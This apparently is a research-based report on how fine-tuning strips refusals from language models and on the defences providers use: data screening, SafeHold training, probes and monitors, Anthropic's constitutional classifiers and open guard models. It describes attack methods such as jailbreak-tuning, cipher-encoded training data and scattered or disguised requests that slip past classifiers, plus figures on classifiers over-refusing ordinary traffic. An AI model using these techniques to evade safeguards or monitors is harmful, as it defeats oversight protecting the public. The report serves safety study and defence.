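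- *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an average harmfulness score of 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, after one pass over Dolly. This was a substantial increase, and two larger models from Alibaba's Qwen family also became more harmful.
- Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found it about as safe after five passes over ordinary data as it had been at the start.

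The number of training passes may account for part of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four small models on five datasets and tested them after every pass with 1,840 harmful requests. Harm generally rose during the first two passes and then declined. Qi and colleagues used a single pass in their main tests of ordinary data, as did the FAR.AI researchers for their 1,000 safe answers. A developer would probably keep the last version, because it tends to do best at the intended task. If so, tests after one pass exaggerate the harm in the models people use. The toolkit also searches automatically for effective training settings, and a typical developer's settings may do less damage.

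The judges are another source of error. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text, labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Even when the answers made sense, a judge that checked for refusals and one that checked for harm could give different results for the same training. The accidental loss is real, since several groups have found it with different models and tests, but nobody can predict its size from the training data.

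### Measuring the safety gap

A harmfulness rate describes what a model is willing to do. It doesn't distinguish a model that gives an accurate answer about a pathogen from one that cheerfully makes something up. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* combines willingness with knowledge:

$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}, \qquad \text{gap} = E_{\text{refusals removed}} - E_{\text{original}}$$

*E* stands for "effective dangerous capabilities". Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless but cover knowledge that a dangerous project would need. Compliance is the share of requests that the model answers in a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous ones. The researchers had to use two sets because they knew of no benchmark that paired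 dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous.

They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The largest, with 405 billion weights, answered 85% of the biology questions correctly and complied with 3% of the dangerous biology requests, so its score was 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was still 85%, but it complied with 80% of the requests. The new score was 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which gives a gap of about 0.65. The same calculation for five sizes of model gives:

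| Llama 3 model, by number of weights | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Compliance, before and after | *E*, before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

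The gap grows with model size, except at 70 billion weights. That model already complied with 18% of the requests before fine-tuning, so there were fewer refusals to remove. Its score after fine-tuning still fits the upward trend.

The exception points to a weakness in using the gap to measure danger, because the gap also depends on how well the original model refused. This matters more for Qwen2.5, the other family in the study. Between the versions with 7 and 72 billion weights, the gap in biology rose from 0.41 to 0.60, mostly because the larger model was better at refusing to begin with. The score with refusals removed rose only from 0.74 to 0.77. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, had a negative gap because it already complied with 74% of the requests and fine-tuning made it worse at answering. The score with refusals removed is therefore more useful for deciding whether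 to publish weights.

Refusals were not much harder to remove from larger models. Removing them took between 8 and 24 training updates for every Llama model in the study, and 20 for the largest. The equipment was more of an obstacle, since the largest model needed eight high-end processors and its own training set-up.

Fine-tuning reduced the models' quality somewhat. On harmless trivia questions, the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.93 to 0.70 and that of the largest from 0.97 to 0.92. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice biology test hardly changed, because such a test checks only which letter the model ranks highest. The two multiple-choice tests that Lermen and colleagues used in 2023 could have missed similar damage. Editing the refusals out without training largely avoided this loss of quality.

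Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, note that they tried only two ways of removing refusals, with small datasets, so a more determined attacker might elicit more dangerous capabilities from the models. The product used as a score could also be too high, because a model may do well on harmless questions about biology but worse on the dangerous request itself.

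### If the model knows little

Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge, so one can argue that its willingness to help with something dangerous hardly matters if it cannot explain how to do it. Lermen and colleagues largely accepted this for the models of their time, calling the scope of misuse risk limited, and based their concern on what later models would be able to do.

The Llama results support part of the objection. The smallest model, with a billion weights, scored 0.33 with its refusals removed, less than half the largest model's score. Even 0.33 overstates its capability, because each test question has four options and random guessing would get 25% right. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero lowers the smallest model's 57% to 43% and the largest model's 85% to 80%. Multiplying these by compliance gives scores of 0.25 and 0.64, which makes the largest model about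 two and a half times as capable as the smallest, rather than twice. Lack of knowledge does limit the harm a model can do, but this limit weakens as models grow, while removing their refusals still takes only a small number of updates.

A high score on such a test does not prove that a model is dangerous, however. It might know only what any search engine would find. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it defines the relevant quantity as uplift:

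$$\text{uplift} = \text{performance with the model} - \text{performance with public tools alone}$$

Performance here means how well people without expert training can plan or carry out an attack. A model that knows a great deal may provide no uplift if all of it is easy to find elsewhere. It may also provide some without knowing any secrets, if it helps a novice turn scattered public information into a workable plan. Trials with human participants can distinguish these cases, which multiple-choice accuracy cannot, but they take far more work than an automatic test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the field of misuse evaluation as methodologically immature, partly because evaluators often do not disclose how they ran their tests.

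The objection is also weaker outside weapons and advanced hacking. Many of the 330 requests in the 2023 study concerned topics such as fraud and political campaigning, where fluent writing may be most of what a person needs. When Lermen and colleagues asked their modified Llama 2 for a newspaper article denying that smoking is harmful, it wrote one that included an invented study. Writing it took no specialised knowledge, and the article was meant to be false.

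Before releasing a model, its developer can test whether a lack of dangerous knowledge makes it safe, by removing its refusals and measuring what harmful tasks it can do. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no published evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, three of the main developers of open-weight models, had done this.

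## Fine-tuning services where the provider keeps the weights, 2023 to 2027

In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. The changed model stayed on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have rejected their data, altered the training, tested the result or filtered its answers. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model faces none of these checks.

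OpenAI had opened its self-serve fine-tuning service that August, and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. With numbers like these, most of the checking has to be automatic. A provider can check at four stages:

| Stage | What the provider can do | What the provider has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Screen the uploaded data | The training |
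| During training | Add safety examples, or limit how far refusals can change | The training |
| After training | Test the finished model | Whether the model goes into service |
| In use | Classify requests and answers | The computers that run the model |

### Screening the uploaded data

Fine-tuning services of the mid-2020s relied mainly on screening customers' training data, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). A classifier checked the uploaded examples, and the provider rejected the dataset if the classifier flagged too many of them.

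Screening improved after 2023. *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a FAR.AI paper by Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), reports that newer moderation systems block attacks that had worked on the earlier services. OpenAI screened its customers' data, and so did Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service through which customers could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, but Google's Vertex AI did not. Bedrock's screen also rejected harmless text that OpenAI's had accepted.

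Disguised training data has nevertheless defeated the screening on both services.

Because Google did not screen the training data, Murphy and colleagues could estimate the effect of screening. They trained Gemini models once on the disguised data they had used elsewhere and once on openly harmful data. The openly harmful data raised the harmfulness score of Gemini 1.5 Flash by around 50 percentage points more than the disguised data did. For the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash the difference was only 10 to 20 points, probably because the disguised data had already brought its score close to the maximum. Screening therefore seems to weaken some attacks that it fails to stop, but it weakens them less when the model loses its refusals easily. The researchers suggest that providers may need to screen data for such models more strictly.

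### FAR.AI's tests on models from four companies

FAR.AI published its first results in February 2025, in *Illusory Safety*. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. They also fine-tuned the open-weight R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, its much larger reasoning model with 671 billion weights. They did not fine-tune R1 itself, so the result does not directly show how easily fine-tuning removes R1's refusals.

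Jailbreak-tuning fine-tunes a model on examples that contain both a harmful request and a jailbreak phrase, so the model learns to comply when the phrase appears. The researchers who developed it suspected that it works so well because it concentrates the training on one weak point.

Before fine-tuning, the four models refused almost every request, and the highest score on the StrongREJECT harmfulness measure was Gemini's 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. No type of request stayed protected. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the DeepSeek model answered every test request at least seven times.

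The July paper extended the tests to nine closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though cost limited the experiments on two of them. The main experiments used 100 harmful examples and three passes over the data. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning gave GPT-4o a score of about 0.35 out of 1, while the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning brought nearly every model close to the maximum. A training job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

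Fifty dollars was more than 250 times the price of the ten-example attack of 2023, mostly because the later jobs trained newer models on far more text, but it is still not much of an obstacle.

The attack did little damage to the models' general knowledge. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, three of the four OpenAI models the researchers checked scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, lost some accuracy after every kind of fine-tuning they tried. The February study found damage that such a test would miss. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests, but the researchers read its answers and found that it had stopped reasoning and wrote much worse. They reported a different version, whose answers they had also read and found mostly detailed.

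DeepSeek's model ended up about as harmful as the closed ones, so keeping the weights private did not protect the refusals in these tests. It did give the providers other ways to intervene, but they were not using these fully. Murphy and colleagues wrote in February that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped the attacks they used on the three closed models. They also warned that these attacks were fairly primitive, and that nobody knew how to guarantee a fine-tunable model's safety against better attacks.

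One result from July was that jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning. A provider could therefore look for dangerous jailbreaks by prompting, which takes little compute, and train the model against the worst of them before offering it for fine-tuning. The evidence comes from a small number of jailbreaks, few of which worked well as prompts alone.

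### Preserving refusals during training

A provider that runs the training can also change what the model learns from a customer's data. The simplest way is to add examples of requests being refused to an ordinary dataset. In the 2023 experiments, this partly reversed the accidental weakening of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, propose a stronger version called SafeHold. They designed it for models that write code, which customers might train to produce malware.

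After harmful fine-tuning, three models complied with at least 97% of the harmful requests in one test. A simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by reading the models' internal state, so the models had kept the information that a request was harmful, but it no longer led them to refuse.

A second experiment suggests that refusals depend on more than the first few words. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful code, then selected 32 requests for which the model still gave a refusing opening a probability of at least 90%. In 22 of these cases, the model began to refuse but then produced harmful content, so protecting only the opening would not have helped in those cases.

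SafeHold therefore protects both the opening and the rest of the refusal. Before any customer's training starts, the provider chooses eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal. At every training step, it adds two terms to the customer's own objective:

$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda L_{\text{anchor}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{refusal}}$$

The first term, $L_{\text{customer}}$, is the usual fine-tuning loss on the customer's data. The anchor term is

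$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the original model's probability distribution over the first token of its answer to the *i*-th harmful request, and $p_i$ is the same distribution in the model under training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is zero if training has not changed how the model begins its answer. The last term, $L_{\text{refusal}}$, falls as the words of the full standard refusal become more probable. The weights $\lambda$ and $\lambda_c$, which default to 0.6 and 1.0, set how much the two safety terms count.

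The provider doesn't need to know which of the customer's examples are harmful. That is an advantage over screening, because the same research found that harmful data without code could damage a model's refusals about code even more than harmful code did.

Tian and colleagues tested SafeHold on five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on 300 harmful examples for two passes, then measured how often it complied with harmful coding requests. They compared SafeHold with five other defences. LiSA, which alternates between training on the customer's task and safety training, came closest to matching it.

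| Average of five models | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Solved coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52% | 4% | 42% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95% | 59% | 38% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with LiSA | 47% | 11% | 35% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with SafeHold | 23% | 3% | 48% |

The models complied less often after SafeHold than before any fine-tuning, so the method added refusals as well as preserving existing ones. Both safety terms mattered. Average compliance was 72% with only the anchor and 43% with only the refusal term. Anchoring the opening and training only the first word of the refusal gave 62% compliance.

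There are several reasons to treat the 23% with caution. The result depends heavily on the weight of the refusal term. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, compliance was 35% at the default weight, but 70% at half that weight and 59% at twice it. The default was the best of three values on the same tests that produced the 23%, and a provider would not know in advance whether it suits a new model. The main tests also used openly harmful data, much of which a screen might have caught. Oddly, models trained to comply with harmful requests refused 59% of harmless ones, which makes the low figure for SafeHold harder to interpret.

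Even if larger tests confirm the result, SafeHold will work only for a provider that runs the training, because anyone with downloaded weights can train without the two extra terms. Customers of a hosted service can't remove the terms, but a customer who knows about them might look for data that weakens refusals in ways the eight requests don't cover.

### Testing the finished model

Once training ends, the provider can test the new model with harmful requests and withhold it if it answers too many. Peng, Allard and Heidel said in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o fine-tuning that the company continuously runs automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitors how customers use them. In 2025, FAR.AI still got harmful answers from fine-tuned GPT-4o models. Either the evaluations missed the damage or OpenAI did not act on the results in time.

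A safety test can miss damage because it samples only some of the ways a customer might phrase a request. A jailbreak-tuned model may refuse a plainly worded request more often than one containing the jailbreak phrase from its training. In FAR.AI's experiments, the harmfulness score depended a good deal on whether the test used the same wording as the training.

Customers also test their models, but usually for performance rather than refusals. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, tells them to set up an evaluation before they start, to check whether fine-tuning has improved performance. As with the study assistant that Qi and colleagues imagined, such an evaluation would not reveal a loss of refusals.

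Murphy and colleagues argue, more radically, that a developer should assess a fine-tunable model as though it had no refusals, because a customer may be able to remove them, and should be able to show that the model could not cause severe harm even then. This standard applies the reasoning behind the safety gap to hosted models. It may be too strict for a service with good filters, since a customer who removes the refusals still has to get the answers past those filters, but it is reasonable for a service that relies on screening alone.

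### Monitoring the model in use

The last check, an external filter on requests and answers, does not depend on the state of the refusals at all.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, whose contributors included researchers at Anthropic, tested four monitors against an attack in which customers teach a model to handle harmful requests in a cipher, so that an ordinary filter detects nothing objectionable. The researchers fine-tuned many versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, some for ordinary purposes such as answering questions about proteins and others for harmful use, and compared the monitors on the resulting models.

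The first was OpenAI's moderation tool, a standard classifier for harmful text. The second was a Claude model instructed to watch for harmful and encoded requests. The customer has not trained this model, so it should be trustworthy, but it may not understand the cipher. The third was the fine-tuned model itself, which understands the cipher. However, its judgement depends on the customer's training, and a malicious customer could train it to approve everything.

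The fourth monitor, a linear probe, reads the fine-tuned model's internal state. As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation in one layer by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the request is harmful:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at the last token of the request, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The provider chooses *w* and *b* by training the probe on examples from several fine-tuned models. Because the probe reads activations, it can use whatever the fine-tuned model has learned about the cipher without prompting the model to assess the request.

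| Monitor | Harmful requests in cipher detected, worst and best of seven tests | Accuracy on models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, worst and best of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation tool | 0% to 0.2% | 65.9% to 99.8% |
| Separate Claude model | 45.8% to 100% | 83.0% to 99.7% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 86.0% to 99.9% |
| Linear probe | 96.8% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

The detection rate of over 99% in the paper's summary is the probe's average. On one cipher not used in its training, the rate was 96.8%. The separate Claude model detected every harmful request in five of the seven tests but fewer than half in another, so a provider that had tried only some of the ciphers could have thought the model reliable.

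Even a highly accurate probe can raise more false alarms than correct ones, because most customers are honest. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and the probe wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. It would then raise about 400 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. The summary describes the probe's false-alarm rates as low to moderate, and they depend on the threshold the provider sets. A provider could use two thresholds, blocking requests that score above the higher one and sending those that score between the two for further review.

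A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers it had not seen, but adding a single family of ciphers to its training examples improved it greatly. The information the probe relied on was spread widely through the model's internal state. When the researchers removed the pattern the probe had used and trained a new probe on what remained, the new one worked almost as well, and they could repeat this about 100 times. This suggests that a provider could train several different probes on the same model, and that a single probe may miss harm that shows up in patterns it does not use.

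The researchers did not test the probes against attackers who know about them. Such an attacker might choose training data that changes the activations as well as the answers. The researchers also left out ciphers that were too hard for the model to learn, and later models may be able to learn those.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared defences that act before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. This supports using defences from several stages, since each might cover another's weakness. However, many of the attacks they compared change the weights directly, which the customer of a hosted service cannot do.

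### OpenAI withdraws its service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the page on which the company announces the retirement of its products, gives three steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used the service could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations could not train new models unless they had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
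- From 6 January 2027, nobody can start a new training job.

The notice gives no reason, but OpenAI gave several in an email to developers. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company as writing that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI added that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and that it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. It did not mention safety. OpenAI had already stopped extending the service to its best models. In June 2026, its guide listed only three models for this kind of fine-tuning, all from the GPT-4.1 family.

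Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The company has scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model in the 2023 experiments), GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026. Others may follow soon after training stops. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions will leave the API on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's list of retirement dates did not include that date in early June, and a technology blog is weak evidence for it.

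Until then, customers can keep using models that have lost their refusals. Screening and protective training come too late for these models, so OpenAI has to rely on further testing and on monitoring their use. OpenAI also plans to close its Evals platform, which customers can use to test their own models, on 30 November 2026.

According to Sawers, who writes for the software company Tessl, businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock as of May 2026. In 2025, FAR.AI found no screening of training data on Vertex AI, though Google may have added some since. Sawers adds that customers can still fine-tune open-weight models with LoRA. Customers who switch to these models will have to run their own safety checks.

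## Classifiers around Claude and beside Llama models

A fine-tuning provider's last check is a filter on requests and answers, which keeps running whether or not the model still refuses. Anthropic runs such filters around its Claude models and has published unusually detailed tests of them. People who run open-weight models can download similar classifiers for free, including Llama Guard from Meta and gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI. Developers make both kinds in much the same way, by retraining a language model to recognise harmful text. But Anthropic controls whether its own classifiers run, while the person using an open-weight model can choose not to run one at all.

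### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules cover both forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Including permitted subjects keeps the filters from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

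A language model without refusal training then writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developers add variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and using a further model to invent new attacks. They also add a large amount of ordinary harmless text, then fine-tune language models on the labelled collection. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

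The 2025 system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier reads the whole request before Claude answers. It also blocks requests that set up a coded answer, which the output classifier might fail to decode.

The output classifier works while Claude is writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer at the first token *t* for which

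$$\sigma(z_t) > \tau$$

Here $z_t$ is the classifier's score for the text so far, $\sigma$ converts it into a probability, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, without waiting for a check of the finished text. But one mistaken high score ends a harmless answer. During training, the developers gradually moved from judging each score separately to judging the highest score so far, which matches how the classifier works in use.

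### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. An untrained person attempting a long technical process needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker may find some answers elsewhere, so the figure only illustrates why partial success may not be enough.

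To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. The researchers estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based partly on self-reported hours. The participants tried to get ten questions answered, but none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The most successful participant got six answers with detail similar to the unprotected model's, counting all the reports that person submitted.

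Many of the better reports came from participants who exploited the scoring. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that earned points through volume. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to come from an error in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers then built a cheaper version with more rules about permitted subjects and looser thresholds, and tested it on requests about chemical weapons. The success rate of automated jailbreaks fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the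 model.

These two sets of results come from different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused far too many requests, while the practical version faced only automated tests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug-bounty programme, but the 2025 paper reports none, possibly because the two cover different rounds of testing.

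### A classifier that reads both sides

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, and others who had Claude replace dangerous terms with innocent ones. The answer then looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the request.

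Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in plain language, but only 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. The gap between the disguises worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They made up for the increase by adding a first classifier that uses less compute, checks every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Since the first classifier doesn't refuse anything by itself, its false alarms only add some computation.

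In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe like the ones that monitored fine-tuned models for ciphers. It reads activations that Claude computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a separate classifier scored the exchange and the system combined the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

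The researchers paid people to attack each version with eight questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost relative to the first system | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
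| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and easy to measure. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final system were exactly as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as weak as the exchange classifier alone, the expected number would be 1.8, so finding one is very weak evidence of improvement. These calculations also assume that the attempts were independent and equally skilled, although the questions, payments and Claude models changed between tests.

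Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, a fall of 87%. The fall is about a third when measured from 0.073%, the rate for the older design as rebuilt for the 2026 paper. The 0.05% and 0.073% rates come from real traffic, but they only approximate the rate of false alarms because some refused requests may be harmful.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The two-stage version before it had also withstood the paid programme, but expert attackers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final version may have similar weaknesses that the paid testers missed.

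### Why the weights have to stay secret

Someone who stole Claude's weights could leave out the classifiers and fine-tune away the refusals, just as someone who downloads an open model can. The probe would offer no more protection than the separate classifier, even though it reads Claude's own activations, because the thief could choose not to run it.

Anthropic also couldn't apply later corrections to a stolen copy of the model. While it runs the service, it can repair a software error, retrain a classifier or suspend an account. According to its safeguards plan, it also uses slower, more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks after they happen, and allows some users to work without the real-time classifiers. It can make these exceptions for individual users because it controls the computers that run the model.

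Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company combined the filter with security for the model weights. Anthropic had released its earlier models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), whose measures against misuse included training the models to refuse requests about weapons. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3, which added stronger measures to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to keep anyone from illicitly obtaining the weights.

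One security measure limits the data that can leave Anthropic's network. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that this should help the company detect and prevent theft. Model weights are easier to guard this way than a password because the files are so large. A file of 350 gigabytes, the size of GPT-3's weights, takes under five minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. At a thousandth of that speed, it takes more than three days, which gives security staff time to notice. These speeds are illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't publish its limits.

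Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires it to protect the weights at this level against theft by non-state adversaries. That wording does not cover theft by a government's intelligence service. There is also little public evidence on theft, because a successful thief would have every reason to keep quiet.

### Classifiers for people who run open models

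Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are meant for deployers, people who offer a product built on an open-weight model. A deployer can run either on requests, answers or both.

Llama Guard is a Llama model that Meta trained to sort text into set categories of harm. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer instead writes a policy, such as what a forum for teenagers allows, and puts it in the prompt with the text to check. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". The classifier reasons about the policy before it gives a label, and the deployer can read the reasoning. OpenAI made two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights, by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models. It judged that its earlier worst-case tests of gpt-oss applied to these versions too.

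A separate classifier helps an honest deployer most when something has gone wrong with the main model. Suppose the company with the study assistant has fine-tuned away some refusals without noticing. The classifier will still check a pupil's question about explosives. If it checks answers as well as requests, it may also reveal the damage, because the company will find more blocked answers in its records than before.

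A malicious user can skip the classifier, just as users of Stable Diffusion could leave out its image filter. Casper and colleagues therefore leave such filters off their list of research problems specific to open-weight models. Publishing the classifier also puts honest deployers at a disadvantage, because attackers can download it and test disguised requests against it as often as they like before they approach the deployer's product. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld some details of its classifiers for security, and it can monitor repeated attempts on its own service.

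The published classifiers' accuracy depends heavily on what they have to judge. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the classifier had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, both slightly above the much bigger GPT-5 at 43.2%. In *CourtGuard* (2026), the smaller version correctly classified 91.9% of a set of human-checked examples.

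Harmful tasks are much harder to recognise when they are written in ordinary professional language. *SafePro* (2026) tested classifiers on unsafe instructions for AI agents that do professional work. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, given a policy written for the test, detected 50.5% of them, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard detected 10.9%. But *Exstill* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5% of a thousand difficult prompts that only seem toxic. That paper promotes a competing classifier, so its comparison needs independent confirmation. Together, these results suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard relies too much on how dangerous a request sounds.

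Larger comparisons find no classifier that is good at everything. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 classifiers in eight fields and found that they had different strengths and blind spots. Among the 18 in *TRACE* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and 4 and OpenAI's safeguard model missed harmful content more often than they blocked harmless content, while Llama Guard 2 did the reverse. Updating to a new version may therefore replace one kind of error with another, so deployers should test the new version on examples from their own product.

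### When the classifier itself is fine-tuned

Deployers may also want to adapt the classifier to their field. A guard model is a language model, so fine-tuning could damage it as it damages refusals. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three published guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, the dataset that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023.

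IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before training and none afterwards, when all its answers were too incoherent to classify. Refusals by another model, WildGuard, fell from 35% to 5%. In a larger test of WildGuard, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

Llama Guard 3 gave a stranger result, because its refusal rate rose from 5% to 15%. The test had only 20 harmful prompts and looked for words typical of a refusal. A guard model normally answers with a label such as "unsafe", so a search for refusals can miss a correct answer. The researchers also measured how well the model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts:

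$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_h - \mu_b \rVert}{\sigma_h + \sigma_b}$$

*F* divides the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by the spread within the two groups. For Llama Guard 3, *F* fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests partial damage. For Granite Guardian, it fell from 0.68 to exactly zero and the answers were incoherent, which suggests that training broke the whole model and not just its ability to recognise harm. A deployer would probably notice such a failure. WildGuard's score rose slightly while its refusals fell, so *F* can't replace a test of what the classifier does.

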